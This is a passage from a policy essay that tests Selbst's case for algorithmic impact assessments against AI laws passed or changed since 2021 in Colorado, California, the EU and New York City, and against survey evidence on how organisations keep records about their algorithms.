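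Metcalf and colleagues also ask who has the authority to demand changes once an assessment is finished. Selbst's scheme only partly resolves this. A regulator could reject an incomplete assessment or enforce a minimum standard. But if a firm met the standard and candidly described a serious harm the standard did not cover, the regulator would have to persuade the firm to change the product. Selbst recognises that a power to reject complete assessments for dealing badly with a harm would amount to regulating the outcome.

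Keeping assessments private also increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Selbst admits this and says regulators need some transparency to guard against it. He would choose between publication and private review according to which produced better assessments. That is hard to judge if only the firms and the regulator can read them, because a captured regulator would report that the assessments were good. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whom Selbst cites, proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, which would be a partial remedy. These groups could read confidential assessments and object when the regulator accepted a poor one, while the firm's competitors would still have no access.

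Outside assessors would be another check if the firms they assess were not paying them. Selbst sees signs of this problem in the unregulated auditing business, where some auditors offer "collaborative" audits and some companies use audits for public relations. Canada's peer reviews, which are compulsory at Levels II to IV, have a similar weakness because the department commissioning a review contacts and selects the reviewers, under guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). A law for private firms could have the regulator assign assessors and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though assessors might still hope to work for those firms later.

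### What power would affected people have?

Selbst is least satisfied with what existing proposals offer the people algorithms affect. Many proposals call for these people's input, but he finds none with a workable method for getting it. The NEPA model's single round of comments allows little discussion, and community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to take part. The European model lets companies decide when it is appropriate to seek people's views. Selbst doubts that companies know how to find the right people or make sense of what they hear.

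Madaio and colleagues give an example of how firms can consult the wrong people. A researcher working on predictive policing software might interview the police who will use it, but not the residents of the neighbourhoods it sends officers to. Including residents would also be difficult, because someone has to decide who represents them and pay for their time, and people grow tired of consultations that change nothing.

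Metcalf and colleagues argue that affected communities should help define impacts. Selbst goes further in one respect, saying that these communities should eventually have some control over the systems, but he does not explain how a law would provide it. The scoring in the Government of Canada's questionnaire gives officials little reason to consult anyone, since only 10 of the 77 mitigation points are for consultation. A project that earned the other 67 points but none for consultation would still get the 15% reduction in its risk score.

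## Do the laws and the evidence since 2021 bear him out?

Since 2021, Colorado, California and the European Union have each passed laws requiring some private firms to assess the risks of automated decisions. Colorado repealed its requirement before it took effect, California's first filings are not due until April 2028, and the European Union has postponed its requirement until December 2027. Selbst's claim that regulators could learn from the records of these assessments is therefore still untested. Most of the evidence on how firms respond comes from a New York City law that requires audits rather than impact assessments.

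### Colorado repeals its assessments

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, put the duty on deployers, meaning businesses that use an AI system to make important decisions about people. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover:

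- the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits;
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it;
- the kinds of data going in and the outputs coming out;
- performance measures and known limitations;
- monitoring after launch.

These questions are mostly open-ended, but none requires the firm to say which alternatives it rejected. The deployer also had to report only what it could reasonably find out, so an employer that bought a ready-made hiring model would have depended on what the vendor chose to explain about its design.

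The attorney general could obtain any assessment within 90 days of demanding it, but the public could not get it through an open records request. This is close to the private review Selbst is willing to accept. The act also presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it complied with these duties, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. This presumption gave firms a good reason to do the paperwork. It also put something like the last stage of Edelman's cycle into law, because a completed process would have counted as evidence of a fair result.

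The legislature first delayed the act from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The Senate had passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the vote record in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

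Senator Lisa Frizell, the minority leader, said the 2024 act would have had a "chilling effect" on attracting technology businesses, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 act was "pretty aggressive". The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

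Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires vendors to tell their business customers what a system is for, what categories of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. Businesses must tell people when they use such a system and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. Vendors and their customers must keep compliance records for three years. The law firm ArentFox Schiff confirms in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* that the annual assessments and the duty of care are gone.

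One part of Selbst's case still holds, because the new act requires vendors to pass on the kind of warning that would help the hospital in his medical example. But the requirement covers only limitations the vendor knows about, so a vendor that never tests its tool on patients with a second condition has nothing to disclose about how the tool works for them.

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late October the attorney general's rules were still in draft. His office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticised this promise on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce because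 it would not bind later enforcement decisions.

Selbst's theory begins with firms reinterpreting a legal duty. Colorado repealed the duty before they could do so, and the theory leaves out this kind of early repeal, which may be the larger danger for an AIA law. The repeal also complicates the worry that reformers get only one chance, since legislators returned to the subject within two years but required less. The new law combines individual rights with internal records, much like the privacy bills Waldman criticized.

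### California collects a count

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has gone further. Its regulations apply to businesses above certain size or data-processing thresholds. These businesses had to begin complying with the risk-assessment rules by 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations* lists the triggers for an assessment, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and training or using automated technology for significant decisions about people.

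A business must finish the assessment before the processing starts, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. For processing already under way, the business has until 31 December 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) still gave that deadline in August.

The questions are fairly open-ended. A business has to explain its purpose in specific terms and describe the likely harms and its safeguards. If it uses automated decision-making, it must also describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. It has to involve the employees who take part in the processing, which is sensible, since they are likely to know why a dataset was a poor fit.

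Very little of this reaches the agency automatically. The law firm Skadden (2025) points out that businesses file information about their assessments but not the assessments themselves. According to another firm, Ogletree Deakins, the filing includes a contact person, the period covered, the number of assessments and an attestation that the business conducted them. If 1,000 businesses each reported three assessments, the agency would know that 3,000 existed and roughly what kinds of processing they covered, but not whether any of the businesses had found a biased hiring model.

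The agency and the attorney general can demand the full reports, which a business must produce within 30 days. What California officials can learn for policy therefore depends on how often they ask and which businesses they ask. If they asked only after a complaint, the reports would be useful for enforcement but would be a poor sample of the industry.

The rules do more for the design goal, because businesses must do the work before launch. Under California's privacy statute, the goal of the assessments is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. But the business itself weighs the risks and benefits, and Selbst expects profit to influence that kind of judgement.

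Some businesses may also be able to avoid the automated-decision trigger. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California counts a system as automated decision-making only if it substantially replaces human judgement. A system does not count if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer that adds a recruiter who does all this has probably improved its hiring, but one whose recruiter approves almost every score has a reason to overstate the recruiter's role in its files. That employer might still need an assessment for another reason, such as processing sensitive data.

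The filing rules may change before the first deadline. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* approved section 7157, which governs what businesses submit. CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November listed that section as one the board might amend. On 4 December the agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy (2026), opened formal public comment on its proposed rules for opt-out signals, the main subject of that agenda item.

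### Europe sends results to the regulator

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. It covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It covers other private firms only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

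The lender is the only one of Selbst's three examples that Article 27 clearly covers. An ordinary private employer can use a hiring model without doing the Article 27 assessment, even though the Act classifies hiring models as high-risk. The cancer tool would fall outside Article 27 if the Act treated it as high-risk only because it was a medical device.

The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The organisation then sends the results to a national market surveillance authority, using a template that the EU's AI Office must write. Because the authority does not have to ask for each assessment, it could build up a useful collection of records. Depending on the template, the result could also be something like Canada's questionnaire.

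The questions concern a system's use more than its design. Elsewhere, the Act requires the design record Selbst wants, as part of the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must prepare. This must cover the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs. Authorities can ask to see it. A hiring-software vendor would have to write this document even though its customers may not have to do an Article 27 assessment, so a European regulator interested in policy learning should probably start with it.

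These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for systems such as those used in credit scoring. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, has since described the delay as giving insurers a "16-month runway", which matches the gap between the two dates.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | California's regulations | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
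|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | On deployment, then yearly and after major changes | Before processing; existing processing by end of 2027 | Before first use |
| Questions | Mostly open, but nothing on rejected alternatives | Mostly open, including the system's logic and assumptions | Open in the law; the template could narrow them |
| Who sees the record | Attorney general on request | Agency gets a summary; full report on request | Authority gets the results |
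| Status, December 2026 | Repealed before taking effect | In force; first filings due April 2028 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Goal it serves best | Design, had it taken effect | Design; policy learning if officials request reports | Policy learning, mainly about use |

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, debated in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is better evidence of what firms do once a duty applies to them. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool gives favourable results to people in different groups, but doesn't examine why the vendor built the tool that way.

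In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not count. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see whether or how an employer uses such a tool, so they cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

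Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths threshold. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Someone who read only the published audits could not tell which explanation was right. A regulator would face the same problem if only the most careful firms filed candid AIAs.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, another study of the law. They concluded that the law's unclear definitions left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what it meant in practice, and that lobbying had narrowed its scope until most companies considered themselves exempt. This looks much like the early stages of legal endogeneity, although no court has had to accept the industry's interpretation.

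The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had found one violation among 32 companies, and state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible ones. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, but complaints were a poor guide to how common violations were, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline did not reach the right place.

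Selbst hopes numerical standards will leave firms less room to interpret a duty in their own favor. New York specified the calculation for these audits but left employers to judge whether they had to do it, which shows that a precise requirement can be ineffective if another part of the law is vague. The audits are not AIAs in Selbst's sense, so they cannot show whether a regulator would learn from developers' explanations.

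### Record-keeping inside organisations

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside organisations that keep records about algorithms. They recruited 400 people with software experience through the survey platform Prolific, then surveyed 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

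Record-keeping was already common, with 87% reporting that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The main purpose was commercial or technical: 74% said the records helped monitor or improve performance, and 65% said they helped check that the system worked or find faults. Chappidi and colleagues expect new legal requirements to be added to these existing records. If so, regulators' needs will compete with the managers' needs that the records were designed to meet.

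Selbst would find the details discouraging. When respondents described the records their organisations kept while building a system, 13 mentioned its operation or use, nine mentioned design, and one mentioned data sources. The question was optional and people may have left things out, but teams do not seem to routinely record why they chose their data.

Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Only 22 said employees had changed their behaviour. One wrote that colleagues had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant", which is the kind of habit Selbst hopes will spread. Twenty reported changes outside their organisation, including among clients and competitors.

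But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described people making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit, so an assessor who arrived during the audit would have found everything in order.

The survey supports Selbst's view that organisations reshape record-keeping and that some employees take it seriously. We cannot tell from it how common either response would be under an AIA law. The respondents were volunteers describing their own workplaces, their answers covered all kinds of records, and few of the questions separated legal duties from internal ones. The researchers did not inspect any of the records.

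### Withholding for other reasons

A firm might keep part of its record private for fear of helping its rivals, as well as for fear of lawsuits. For example, an AI developer might let an outside evaluator study internal data on how fast its models are improving, but remove the most informative evidence from the published report because rivals could use it to move faster.

The developer might want to protect a commercial advantage, or it might believe that faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. The public could not see the evidence that would help it tell which was the reason.

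In this hypothetical case, the evaluator could still announce that one of the developer's earlier reports was wrong, without releasing the evidence. A regulator with a legal right to the data could do the same without the developer's invitation. Either way, readers would have to trust the reviewer's judgement about evidence they could not check.

### Policy learning and Selbst's later work

No regulator has yet been able to use assessments filed under the Colorado, California or European mandates to rewrite a rule. Colorado's legislators rewrote their law without any mandatory assessments to read, so they lacked information in the way Selbst had warned about. Canada has repeatedly revised its questionnaire, but there the government was learning how to improve its own form. In New York, the most useful information about the law came from students, researchers and state auditors rather than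 from the documents employers published.

Selbst has also written about more direct regulation. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he and Solon Barocas argued that the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing power to regulate unfair business practices against discriminatory AI. The Commission can investigate vendors, which most discrimination laws do not cover, and it does not have to wait for a rejected applicant to gather evidence. This approach relies less on the firm's goodwill than an algorithmic impact assessment does, though investigators would still benefit from a record the vendor made at the time.

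Selbst's CV lists a March 2022 talk on explanation and transparency at a workshop held by a California privacy agency, which was then preparing its rules. It also lists *Generating Governance* (2024), his introduction to an essay series on strategies and challenges in AI regulation, and a project on generative and predictive AI with Barocas, Venkatasubramanian and Jennifer Wang. The four argue that regulators developed many of their tools for predictive systems, such as hiring models, and that some of those tools' assumptions fail for generative AI. A general-purpose chatbot, for instance, has no single use to evaluate.

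That makes its effects hard to predict in an AIA. Colorado's new act mostly avoids the problem by excluding chatbots that provide information or generate content, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions about people and their acceptable use policies forbid that use.
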